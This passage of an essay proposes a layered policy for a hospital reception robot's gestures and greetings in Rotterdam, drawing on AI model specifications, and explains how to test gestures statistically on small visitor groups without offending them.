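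OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that a model's style can adapt to what people prefer. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The same structure would work well for a robot's manners.

A duty to follow relevant social norms doesn't settle whether a robot in Rotterdam should bow to a Japanese visitor, because both Dutch and Japanese norms could be relevant. Another passage of the Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), helps more. It says that a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending, but the principle also applies to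 a robot that predicts from a visitor's passport that they want a bow. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

In the new constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic discusses how Claude should weigh helpfulness to the company itself, to the operators who build products on Claude and to end users. If a reception robot ran on Claude, the operator would be the robot's maker or the hospital, and the user would be the visitor. The operator and user would presumably make most of the choices about manners, within Anthropic's limits.

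Some localization may happen without anyone choosing it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude expresses different values in different languages, leaning most toward warmth in Arabic and Hindi and most toward rigor in English and Russian. If a robot used such a model to choose its gestures and expressions, it might smile more broadly when a visitor switched from English to Hindi. Makers can check for this by running the same conversation in every language the robot speaks and comparing the movements.

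Hussain and colleagues wrote explicit rules for a robot's physical behavior, but for a research prototype, not a product. They note that identifying people by badge works at a conference but not in museums or public services, where visitors don't register in advance. A hospital needs rules that work even when there is no information about the person.

### A layered policy for a hospital reception robot

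A robot at the reception desk of a large hospital in Rotterdam might greet visitors, answer questions and sometimes lead people to a ward. Its visitors would come from dozens of countries, and many would be ill or frightened. A workable policy would have four layers, each with a different person or body in charge.

| Layer | Who decides | How it changes | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
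| Safety and honesty signals | The manufacturer, following safety standards | New tests, then an update to every robot | People in every group understand the signal and act on it in time |
| Restrained opening | The hospital, within limits the manufacturer sets | A yearly review, or sooner after complaints | Few people in any group find it rude or cold |
| Local emblems | A panel of residents | The panel adds a gesture after a test and suspends it after a credible complaint | People in every group understand the gesture, and almost nobody finds it offensive |
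| Personal settings | The person the robot is dealing with | She changes them whenever she likes | People can find the settings, and the robot follows them |

The safety and honesty signals are the same for everyone. The robot raises its palm only to mean "stop", flashes a light before it moves, and shows another light whenever its camera is recording. It never claims to be human. A patient may ask for these signals to be louder or slower, but neither she nor the hospital can turn them off.

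The restrained opening is a small nod, a short look and a spoken hello from about 140 cm away. Hussain and colleagues' prototype has a similar fallback, but here everyone gets this greeting, so it doesn't reveal how the robot has classified a person. The hospital can adjust it within limits, for example by lengthening the nod. The manufacturer should recheck the distance for each new robot model, because a tall humanoid and a wheeled box may not feel equally close at the same distance.

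Local emblems, such as a gesture of thanks, are optional. The residents' panel decides which ones the robot may use in front of a mixed public. If the panel can't agree on a gesture, the robot uses words.

*LIVS* (2025) offers a precedent from urban planning. Residents compared images of public spaces, and the researchers used their judgments to train an image generator. About half of the comparisons were neutral. *LIVS* interprets this as a sign of persistent tensions, but some residents may not have had a preference. A panel on gestures should ask which explanation applies, because a robot can use the same gesture as everywhere else if residents don't mind, but should leave it out if they are divided.

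Personal settings override the opening and the emblems. A patient can ask for a bow, no eye contact or more distance by speaking to the robot or by using its screen or her phone, and she doesn't have to explain why. Hussain and colleagues suggest letting users override their robot's distance rules because neurodivergent people may want a different distance. A setting affects only how the robot treats the person who chose it. The robot deletes it when she leaves unless she asks the hospital to keep it.

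Suppose a woman arrives with her elderly father and chooses Turkish on the screen. The robot switches to Turkish but keeps the same gestures, because choosing a language doesn't mean she is asking for Turkish manners. Her father steps back, so the robot stays farther away for the rest of the conversation. It points to the elevator with an open right hand and tells them which floor they need. When a porter rushes past with a bed, it raises its palm and says "stop" in Turkish and Dutch, whatever settings anyone has chosen.

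### Testing for the worst-served group

The hospital has to set a pass mark for each group of visitors, because a high overall average can hide a group that misses a warning. It should test safety signals by checking whether people stop in time, since someone may describe a signal correctly in a questionnaire but react too late in a corridor.

Ruling out rare offence takes a large sample. If nobody in a sample of n people objects to a gesture, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of objection is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than 5% of a group find a gesture offensive, it needs about 60 people from that group and no objections. To show that fewer than 1% do, it needs about 300. The hospital has to recruit people from small groups deliberately, because a random sample of 1,000 visitors would contain only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the public, and even if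 none of them objected, up to 14% of the group might.

If the hospital picked 12 residents at random for the panel, a group that makes up 2% of residents would also usually have nobody on it. Ratto and colleagues point out that surveys reflect existing inequalities, and suggest weighing people's views by fairness and expertise as well as by numbers. The hospital could reserve places for small groups, and it should let panel members object in private, since people may not want to contradict a community leader sitting next to them.

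Wu and Bodhwani consider labels such as nationality, age and disability most defensible for defining and checking a population, not for assuming what any one member thinks. A policy could therefore use these labels to recruit people but not to decide how to greet them. A hospital can ask 60 Turkish volunteers whether a gesture offends them without concluding that the next Turkish visitor will agree. But it can divide people only so finely, because each further division, such as by age and sex within each nationality, leaves fewer people in each group and makes the results less certain.

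### Cost, questions and unpredictability

The most obvious objection is cost, since testing emblems on 60 people from each of 20 groups takes 1,200 people, which a small clinic can't afford. But a clinic can leave out the local emblems, because a robot that talks doesn't need them. The manufacturer can spread the cost of testing the safety signals and the opening across all its customers. Personal settings cost much less to test, because people only have to show that they can use them.

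Asking people what they prefer is also a burden. Spending eight seconds asking each of 500 daily visitors about greetings would take more than an hour of their combined time each day, to improve a gesture that lasts two seconds. Someone on the way to see a dying relative shouldn't have to answer the question. The robot should therefore make its settings easy to find but raise them only with people it will meet repeatedly, such as patients on a long stay. The 97% in the greeting calculation is a reasonable target for a ward but a poor one for a lobby.

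Optional settings also favor people who are confident, healthy and good with screens. A patient with dementia may never change hers, and a relative who changes them for her may follow their own taste rather than hers. The robot's starting behavior has to be good enough for people who will never get anything else, so the hospital should include these people in its tests.

Another objection is that the robot becomes harder to predict. A nurse who sees it bow to one patient and nod to the next may think it has ranked them. The policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The robot never picks a greeting at random, its safety signals don't change, and its manners toward a person change only when she asks or, as with her father's step back, when she clearly moves. The hospital can also record which rule produced each gesture, so that staff can find out why the robot made it. The record shouldn't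 identify patients.

Finally, a restrained greeting may seem too cautious in a place where nearly everyone shares a custom. In a Japanese town where 98% of visitors would like a bow, greeting everyone with a nod would disappoint many people to spare the other 2%. The residents' panel could vote to make the bow the standard greeting. The hospital should then check how the 2% feel about it and show them how to change the greeting.
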